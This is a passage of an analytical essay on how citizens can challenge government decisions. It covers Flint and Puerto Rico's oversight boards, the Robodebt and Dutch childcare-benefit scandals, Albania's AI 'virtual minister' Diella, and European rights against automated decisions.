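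The federal appeals court accepted much of this reasoning when it upheld Public Act 436. "Plaintiffs are still provided a vote," Rogers wrote, since the act leaves local officials in place and only transfers their powers. He added that citizens could vote out those officials, the legislators who passed the act and the governor who appointed the manager. The court found that the US Constitution gives people no right to elect their local government, but its ruling did not settle whether those votes gave anyone control over the water.

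Elections for governor gave Flint very little power. Snyder won re-election in November 2014, seven months after the switch, by about 128,000 votes. He would still have won if each of Flint's roughly 99,000 residents, including children, had cast an extra vote against him. Term limits then barred him from running again, so when Ambrose overruled the council, the governor was in the same position as Barro's officeholder in a final term.

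Other Michigan voters had no strong reason to act on Flint's behalf, because they did not drink its water and most lived in places that would never have a manager. The burden also fell unevenly by race. At the peak in 2013, according to *Do Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures in the Context of Democracy*, managers governed 52 percent of the state's African-American population. The trial court allowed only the lawsuit's racial discrimination claim to continue, and the plaintiffs withdrew it so that they could appeal on the rest.

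The state's authorization was also weaker than supporters of emergency management assume. When voters could judge emergency management by itself, in the 2012 referendum, they rejected it. Supporters can point out that the replacement law was different and that voters re-elected Snyder two years later, but in that election voters were also judging everything else he had done.

State elections can justify taking over a bankrupt city's budget, but they cannot substitute for a challenge by the people a particular decision harms. Those people are too few to decide the election, and everyone else has other issues to vote on. A state can allow both the takeover and such challenges. The task force proposed letting residents and local officials appeal a manager's decisions. According to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *Flint task force suggests replacing EMs with 3-person panels*, a legislative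 committee wanted to replace the single manager with a team of three that included a community ombudsman.

Appeals would slow a rescue, since almost every cut harms someone who might appeal. If appeals covered only threats to health and safety, the delay would be modest. Flint spent most of a year preparing to use the river, which left plenty of time for a hearing where someone might have asked about corrosion. As of July 2025, the sections of Public Act 436 on managers' powers had not changed since the legislature passed them in 2012.

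### Puerto Rico's oversight board

Flint's residents had a small share in electing the government that overruled them, and Puerto Ricans have less. In 2016, when the island's government owed more than $70 billion, the US Congress created a Financial Oversight and Management Board to control its finances. The president appoints the seven voting members, mostly from lists that congressional leaders supply, while Puerto Rico's elected governor has a seat without a vote. The board can impose its own budget in place of the legislature's. The law forbids the island's government to supervise the board and bars federal trial courts from reviewing the board's decisions to certify budgets and fiscal plans.

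Puerto Ricans are American citizens, but those who live on the island cannot vote for president, and their one delegate in the House of Representatives cannot vote on the final passage of bills. They therefore cannot vote out the politicians responsible, as Rogers told Michigan's voters to do. In 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the president's appointment of the board's members without Senate confirmation. It reasoned that their duties are mainly local, although no local voter had any part in choosing them.

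The board's defenders can point to a 2022 restructuring that cut the central government's debt by about 80 percent, which the island would have struggled to achieve alone. But Puerto Ricans have had little control over the board, even through mass protest. In July 2019, demonstrations over leaked messages and corruption forced their elected governor to resign. Many of the protesters also opposed the board's spending cuts, but the board stayed in place. President Trump dismissed most of its members in August 2025, and Puerto Rico's voters had no more say in that than in the members' appointment.

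## Appeals that do not correct the government: Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits

Flint's council could object to the river water but had no power to stop it. In Australia and the Netherlands, people whom the government wrongly accused of owing it money could take their cases to independent tribunals and courts, and both countries held free elections throughout. Both governments still made the same wrongful demands for years. Australia's did so despite repeatedly losing before a tribunal, while in the Netherlands the highest administrative court ruled in the government's favor.

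### How averaging produced a debt

Australians who receive benefits while working part-time or casually often have to report their earnings every fortnight, because higher earnings reduce that fortnight's payment. The tax office knows only what each employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. In 2015 the government began looking for overpayments by dividing that total evenly across the fortnights and treating the average as what the person had actually earned in each one. The scheme became known as Robodebt because it was largely automated.

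Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 in a fortnight (the real rules are more complicated). She earned nothing while on benefits and reported this truthfully, so she was entitled to every payment. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 in earnings over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. At that income her benefit would have been A$300, so she seems to have been overpaid by A$300 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The department would demand A$3,900 plus a 10 percent "recovery fee", for a total of A$4,290.

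Peter Whiteford wrote an expert report on income averaging for the official inquiry into robodebt. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he noted that the method suited students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before 2015, a compliance officer checked the most likely overpayments by hand and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech he gave as president of the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, described how the scheme dropped this step. The department sent the recipient an income figure, and she had to supply the details to contradict it. She might need payslips from a job she had left years earlier, and the department no longer used its own powers to get information from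 employers. If she did not reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed that she owed the money and took it from her benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

The law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014 that the planned scheme was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law. Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, reported in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the government raised about 794,000 unlawful debts, totaling A$1.75 billion, against some 526,000 people. He added that only 7 percent of the department's clients had stable fortnightly earnings, according to its data.

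### Cases the government could afford to lose

A recipient could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review her debt without paying a fee. The tribunal's first tier heard such cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a hearing at the second tier, which usually did publish its decisions. A first-tier decision settled one person's debt but did not bind tribunal members hearing later cases.

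In March 2017 Carney heard a Robodebt case. He sent the department questions about the law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and set the department's decision aside. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for an appeal, so the department accepted the result for that recipient only. It did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, and it continued averaging.

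The Canberra Times reports that Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. In September he learned that his appointment would end after almost 40 years of service. The official inquiry did not find enough evidence to infer that anyone had removed him to protect the scheme.

Carney counts 220 first-tier rulings against Robodebt. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found 431 between 2016 and 2022, according to Kyrou. Its count includes decisions that rejected averaging as evidence without calling it unlawful, which may explain the difference. The department appealed none of them to the second tier. In May 2018 it was advised not to appeal one ruling, on the grounds that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

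The average debt was about A$2,200, so if the debts in those 431 cases were typical, losing all the cases in private cost the government less than A$1 million. A public defeat would have endangered the full A$1.75 billion. Reversals therefore did little to deter the government, since it had to repay only the few people who appealed.

Tribunal members had accepted averaging in about 114 other decisions, so the department could argue that the law was unsettled. But the Royal Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant legislation. The department could also have appealed to resolve any doubt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment, which held that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them so that a court could settle the matter.

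Carney estimates that only 5 in 10,000 of the unlawful debts reached the tribunal. This is consistent with the 431 decisions against averaging, or 5.4 per 10,000 debts. Including the 114 decisions that accepted averaging raises the rate to 6.9. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because these counts leave out people who withdrew or settled before a decision. Some people had several debts, so the rate per person is also higher, at about 10 in 10,000 (545 decisions among 526,000 people). Even at that rate, roughly 999 in every 1,000 people never got a tribunal ruling on averaging.

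### Cancelling a debt to avoid a judgment

The Federal Court could decide the legal question in public, and its decision would bind the department. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt there in February 2019. In May, as the hearing approached, the government wiped the debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. The government also wiped the debt of a second challenger, Deanna Amato, but it had already collected money from her and would not pay interest on it, so a dispute remained. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared her debt invalid.

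The scheme finally ended in June 2020. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews under the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 from early 2017 onwards. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place in the period that began around the time of Carney's first ruling. This gives an indication of the delay's effect, although not every review produced a debt.

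Officials had another chance to stop in 2018, after Carney published his argument in a law journal. The Department of Social Services asked a law firm for advice, and in August the firm delivered a draft concluding that the legislation did not permit averaging. The department never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

### A whole year's allowance for one mistake

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of what parents pay for childcare, with more help for those on low incomes, and parents must pay the rest. The tax administration pays the allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimate. In the early years, officials sometimes checked the figures as much as five years later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, says that officials reclaimed the entire year's allowance if they found an error, such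 as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' contribution. The parents had already spent the money on childcare.

Suppose care costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 80 percent. The parents receive €8,000 and owe the remaining €2,000, but have proof of paying only €1,800. A proportionate rule would give them 80 percent of the €9,800 that they and the state paid for care, so they would return €160. Under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach, they had to return the full €8,000.

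Politicians pressed for more checks in 2013, after a Bulgarian gang used fake addresses to claim other Dutch benefits fraudulently. The tax administration selected suspicious applications with a self-learning model trained on correct and incorrect ones. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials then examined the selected applications by hand and could demand more documents. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The model did not cancel allowances itself, but it influenced who had to produce paperwork, and a single gap in that paperwork could cost an applicant a year's allowance.

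Officials also caused much of the harm without the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped the allowances of whole groups of its customers before investigating them individually. They assumed, without data, that 80 percent of these parents were in the wrong. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the investigation found no fraud at the agency.

Parents whom the tax administration judged guilty of malice or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan that suited their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for a debt of €8,000 means €333 a month, or risk losing their car or home. Between 2012 and 2019, officials gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A random check later found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria. In some of these cases the file contained no clear evidence against the parents,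 while in others officials had not told them the reasons or had not properly recorded them. Some of these parents may have been guilty, but many had no fair chance to answer the accusation because they did not know its grounds.

### A court that took the government's side

Parents who complained could reach only a central telephone line. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reports that officials seem to have been instructed internally in 2013 not to help the affected parents. The tax administration also seems to have withheld its general instructions from the files it gave the courts. A judge who saw only one family's papers could hardly tell that officials were treating many other families the same way.

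Some parents nevertheless won in the lower courts. The Australian department avoided appeals, but the Dutch tax administration took these cases to the highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, and won. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised that the tax administration could reduce the allowance in proportion to the error, and had called the stricter reading only "arguable". The tax administration chose the stricter reading and wanted a precedent to support it.

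That approval made leniency harder. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted the parents in one affair to pay only the contributions they had missed. On 19 December a Council of State ruling left full repayment in place. His officials then advised him that he had no other legal option, and he gave way.

Dutch law let judges consider whether a decision was proportionate only where the legislation left officials some discretion, and the judges thought the childcare rules left none. Parliament was partly responsible because it had passed the law on allowances without a general hardship clause, even though the Council of State's separate advisory division had recommended one. But on 23 October 2019 the court reinterpreted the law and applied the principle of proportionality. Parliament had not changed the repayment rules in the meantime, so the court could probably have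 done this years earlier. In 2021 Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the court, apologised for having taken "a strict line for too long" (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*).

### Where the challenges failed

| Stage | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, and the department did not pass them on | Parents often got no clear reasons, and the courts apparently got incomplete files |
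| Burden of proof | Recipients had to disprove an averaged income | Parents had to document their costs and payments for the whole year |
| Cost of appeal | No fee, but a search for old records and the stress of a dispute over debt | Long delays, and often a second case for parents who won the first |
| Forum's deference | Low, since about four in five rulings on averaging went against the department | High, since the top court upheld full repayment until October 2019 |
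| Reach of a ruling | One person's debt | Every parent in the same position, usually to their disadvantage |

In both countries, putting the burden of proof on the debtor harmed the most people, because it also affected those who never appealed. A government that must prove each debt has to find evidence before it can collect. If the debtor must disprove the debt instead, people who have lost their papers, fallen ill or believed the official letter will pay money they do not owe.

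The later stages failed in opposite ways, so a reform that would have helped one country might have done little for the other. In Australia, most tribunal members who considered averaging already rejected it, so bolder members could not have achieved much. Publishing the tribunal's decisions might have ended the scheme in 2017. In the Netherlands, the top court's decisions spread the harsh rule to other cases. Dutch parents needed judges willing to ask whether it was fair to reclaim €8,000 over a gap of €200.

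These failures did not happen in countries with generally weak institutions. The Venice Commission considers the Netherlands "a well-functioning state with strong democratic institutions", and it describes similar affairs elsewhere. Norway misapplied European law for years and imprisoned some people for benefit fraud they had not committed, while Ireland unlawfully charged elderly people for residential care for nearly three decades. These cases show that a country can have fair elections and independent courts and still leave a large group of people with almost no way to correct a particular policy, though a handful of scandals cannot show how common the problem is.

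### What stopped the two schemes

Challenges eventually succeeded in both countries, which counts against calling either government's authorization entirely nominal. In Australia, a court case ended the practice after hundreds of tribunal decisions had failed to do so. In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, and lawyers, a few members of parliament and journalists kept pressing the issue. Questions from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws in 2019 helped persuade the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, that the case against the CAF 11 parents was too weak.

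Ministries slowed parliament's response by giving it poor information. A month after the Ombudsman's report, the government told members that it had no evidence of parents suffering unnecessarily. Eric Wiebes, the minister who signed that answer, later called it idiotic. A legal adviser inside the tax administration had recommended compensation in March 2017, but parliament received her full memo only in late 2020. The Venice Commission also heard that governing parties strongly discouraged their own members from criticizing the government.

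Robodebt was a clear case of weak contestation, since a recipient who appealed had a good chance of clearing her own debt but could not stop the scheme. Dutch parents who challenged full repayment as disproportionate were worse off. Until October 2019, they could get a proper hearing before the highest court, but it would not consider that objection, so their right of appeal on that point was close to nominal.

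Some of the harm in both countries was permanent. Two Australian mothers told the Federal Court about sons who had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* reports that hundreds of Dutch children were removed from their parents' homes.

Voters had little to do with ending either scheme. Australia's governing coalition won re-election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running, and lost office only in 2022, after the scheme had ended. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare affair on 15 January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker. In the election that March, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, the VVD, came first again and gained a seat. The Socialist Party, which had collected victims' cases and publicized them, fell from 14 seats to 9. The pandemic dominated that campaign, and a general election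 covers too many issues at once to reliably punish a government for one of them, so the result does not show that voters approved of what had happened. Elections may still have helped indirectly, since a government two months away from one had good reason to be seen taking responsibility.

### Compensation and sanctions

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation for Robodebt's victims, on top of refunds and about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, counts about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to those who asked for an individual assessment will start only in mid-2028, more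 than 11 years after Carney's first ruling.

The settlement also means that no court will decide whether public servants knowingly acted unlawfully, as the law lecturer Christopher Rudge explains in The New Daily's *Robodebt compensation is a win for victims*. The claimants' lawyers had planned to argue that officials deliberately or recklessly abused their powers.

That left the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It changed course after heavy criticism and published its findings in March 2026. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two former officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its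 2017 investigation of Robodebt, which helps explain why that investigation did not stop the scheme. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, objected to the lack of criminal referrals and public hearings and argued that a culture of compliance had done more harm than a couple of bad actors.

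In the Netherlands, about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each by late 2021, while thousands more waited for the state to assess their cases. That December, the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality, a payment from one part of the state to another. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that government, parliament and judges had all failed, and that many of the errors remained in the system. According to NL Times, the inquiry warned that without reform "the next scandal could easily happen again".

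Australia has reformed the stage of appeal that most clearly failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-tier decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and the tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 must now publish them. Its president must also report systemic errors to ministers, and can send an important case to a senior panel whose decisions other members have to consider. The tribunal can compel a department to attend, which Carney could not do. Kyrou, who became its first president, thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. They could help people who never appeal, provided that somebody else does and the case reaches a decision. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle, much as the government avoided one in court by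 wiping Masterton's debt.

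## AI systems that already hold public roles

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch risk model only chose which parents' papers officials would check. Albania went further and gave a computer program a ministerial title. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included a "virtual minister" called Diella. Rama promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). In November 2026, the government was still preparing to build the procurement system in which Diella was supposed to take these decisions.

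### What Diella does

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it answers questions and helps people obtain documents. By that September it had helped issue 36,600 documents. The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing the government for €1 million. She says her contract covered only the website's assistant. The government rejects her claim. Shehu's February 2026 article, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described Diella as still technically a chatbot. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

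Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs Diella. According to Anliker in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, AKSHI built the chatbot with Microsoft and reports directly to the prime minister. AKSHI's director and deputy director have been under investigation since December 2025 on suspicion of rigging tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged both but indicted nobody by August 2026, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts.

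Prosecutors in the same case suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If the prosecutors are right, it was dangerous for him to use his legal right to appeal, and software that ranks bids would not have protected him.

The plans for Diella have become more modest. In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was about to begin and that Diella was being prepared for it. The program would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, and would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's summary of the speech, humans will still make the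 decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gave autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, as the target for using AI in procurement.

Human officials would therefore sign the contracts. A company that loses a tender can complain to the body that ran it and then to Albania's Public Procurement Commission, whether or not software helped to compare the bids. The software itself is much less regulated. The Albanian Helsinki Committee (KShH) and the research centre SCiDEV reviewed the country's AI rules in December 2025 and found technical guidance but no clear legal duties, and no mechanisms for oversight, responsibility or assessing the effect on human rights (KShH and SCiDEV 2025).

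### The case in the Constitutional Court

Diella's title comes from two decrees that President Bajram Begaj issued in September 2025, one appointing Rama and the other his ministers. The decrees made the prime minister responsible for the virtual minister, and Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* interpreted them as creating a virtual ministry. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports their argument that neither the constitution nor any law provided for the new structure or its powers.

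The court rejected the request by majority vote on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), opens with the broad principle that using artificial intelligence cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. The court then considered three possible constitutional grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied.

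The court can review general rules, but it found that these provisions affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. It can also settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers. The judges accepted that such a dispute may exist even when the branches deny it, but the 39 members lacked standing to bring one because they were neither a party to it nor directly harmed by it. The court can also examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office and was properly appointed. It held that the decrees, regardless of their wording, had not put an actual office-holder in place.

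The full decision followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the virtual minister as a program that has no legal capacity and cannot act independently. The court therefore held that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The court also found that it is not a ministry, since it has no organization, property or legal responsibility of its own, and called it an instrument for processing data in public procurement. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

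The ruling on standing leaves a gap in who can bring a challenge. The 39 members exceeded the one-fifth of parliament needed to request a review of general rules, but the court found no general rule to review. Parliament as a whole might have had standing in a dispute over powers, but Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025 and had no reason to sue its own leader. American legislators in a similar position declined to investigate a president from their own party.

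### Answerable prime minister or unanswerable minister

Rama's supporters can read the ruling as confirming that no power changed hands. Parliament can question Rama about Diella and dismiss him, voters can remove him, and bidders can appeal against individual contracts. The court also called Diella a tool, so officials cannot blame it for decisions that the law assigns to a person. This reading fits the facts so far. If Diella has not awarded a contract, no bidder has lost one to a minister they could not challenge.

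His opponents can reply that the country still has a named minister that no forum will examine. Eight days after the court published its reasons, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported a video in which the "virtual minister" presented the procurement reform. Diella cannot face the questions, dismissal and perhaps prosecution that a human minister could face for misleading parliament about a tender, and the court has explained why the rules for ministers do not cover Diella.

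So far, the objection is mostly about publicity. Rama can answer for a chatbot as he would for any government website, and a misleading title does not by itself deprive people of a remedy. The court's principle will face a harder test once the procurement system is running. Suppose ten companies bid to build a road, Diella ranks them on 60 criteria, and an official signs the contract with the top-ranked one. The official has legally made the decision, but if she has an hour to review the file and must justify any departure from the ranking, Diella's ranking determines the winner in practice.

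The court did not have to consider such a case. Its principle that a tool cannot take over public powers describes where legal responsibility lies, but does not prevent an official from deferring to the tool. The judges declined to review the decrees, so the principle had no effect on them. A losing bidder could still cite it to argue that an official had handed over a decision that was legally the official's to make.

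### AI candidates

Diella received its title by decree, but a few people have asked voters to give an AI system political power, with very little success. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He received 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary. In Brighton, England, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament in July 2024 as "AI Steve", an avatar that would discuss policy with residents and tell him how to vote. He finished last with 179 votes. In September 2025, Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party without a seat in the national parliament, announced that an AI would lead it, with a doctoral student, Koki Okumura, as the formal leader.

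A human held the legal position in each case, so if Miller or Endacott had won, voters could have removed him at the next election. But the human might not have controlled the system. During Miller's campaign, OpenAI disabled his chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. A mayor who governed through such a chatbot would depend on a company that the city's voters did not choose. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* contrasts systems meant to propose policies or gather voters' wishes with Diella, which is meant to work on public contracts. By that account, Diella's role is narrower but more directly involved in public spending.

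### European rights to challenge an automated decision

The European Union has tried to protect people directly from automated decisions, whoever is formally in charge. Since May 2018, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Automatic refusal of a loan or a welfare benefit would normally qualify.

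Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. A government agency will usually rely on a law instead. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify them. People therefore have a less definite right to challenge a decision by a welfare office than one by a bank, even though they can switch banks.

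The word "solely" in the article also allows a lender that buys credit scores to argue that its own employee made the decision, while the company that calculated the score argues that it decided nothing. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, but the agency described its method only in general terms and kept the weight of each factor secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, only the lender would owe her an explanation, and it would be unable to provide one.

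SCHUFA matters for public bodies because the court considered what had determined the outcome rather than who had signed off on it. The Albanian court faced a different question and considered whether the program had legal personality. Under the SCHUFA approach, a ranking that officials nearly always followed could count as a decision even though a person signed each contract.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided how much explanation people can demand of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the assessment had used and how. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could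 be. For example, a company might explain that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human was involved in the decision. These include systems used to assess benefits, credit and job applications. The right applies if the decision seriously affects someone and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does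 not give her a new right to have the decision changed, so she still has to seek that from a court or appeal body.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement covers the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But the postponed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so in practice people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

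Albania is not in the EU, but its data protection law follows the European model, and its government describes its draft AI law, Këshilli i Ministrave's *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale*, as fully aligned with the AI Act. Rights under these laws would do little for the bidders Diella is supposed to judge. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention public procurement. A road builder that lost a contract because of Diella's ranking would have to rely on ordinary procurement appeals.

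Nobody seems to keep a full count of how often people use these rights or win. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) draws on more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from the regulation's first four years. By comparison, SCHUFA alone holds data on about 68 million people. Published cases cannot supply a success rate, because they are not a random sample and many disputes no doubt end privately when a company corrects a mistake. But the small number suggests that few people take a challenge as far as a regulator or a court. Under Robodebt, too, hardly any recipients went to the tribunal, although those who did usually won.

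### When a human reviewer makes a difference

In guidelines from 2017 and 2018 on Article 22 of the GDPR, European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement from a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, organizations could avoid the article's protections by adding an employee who approved everything and claiming that the decision was no longer solely automated.

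The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber in 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, and the drivers won access to information about the decisions. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that the human review was real. The courts could disagree because the record may look the same whether an employee studies a file or just clicks "approve".

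The American case *State v. Loomis* shows that a reviewer with full authority may still be unable to check the software. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had linked the car to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced him to six years in prison, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

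Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, noting that he could check the answers and public records used for the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. He could have corrected a wrong number of previous arrests, but he could not find out how much each arrest had counted or whether it deserved that weight. Under the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a European company claiming a similar trade secret would at least have had to show it to a court or regulator.

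The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of similar offenders rather than the individual, and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minorities fairly. An unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that such warnings would make judges more sceptical, since they do not indicate how much to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that her court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. A body that hears complaints without understanding the evidence will struggle to tell whether they are well-founded.

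Research suggests that people are influenced by algorithmic advice but do not always follow it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia after judges began to receive risk scores. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges often departed from the tool's advice. In particular, they remained lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk. They apparently thought that youth made a person less blameworthy, a consideration that a forecast of future crime leaves out.

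*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments in which participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whichever source it came from. The third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this bias. The scandal may have made officials more careful, though the experiment cannot show how long that effect would last.

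Gaudeul and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gave hiring and lending tasks to 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can hardly notice that the system rejects women more often than men, because the pattern appears only across many cases. Dutch judges had the same trouble when each saw a single family's file.

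From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to official data collected by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Panoptykon blamed lack of time and fear of supervisors, among other reasons. Jobseekers had no formal way to appeal against their profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

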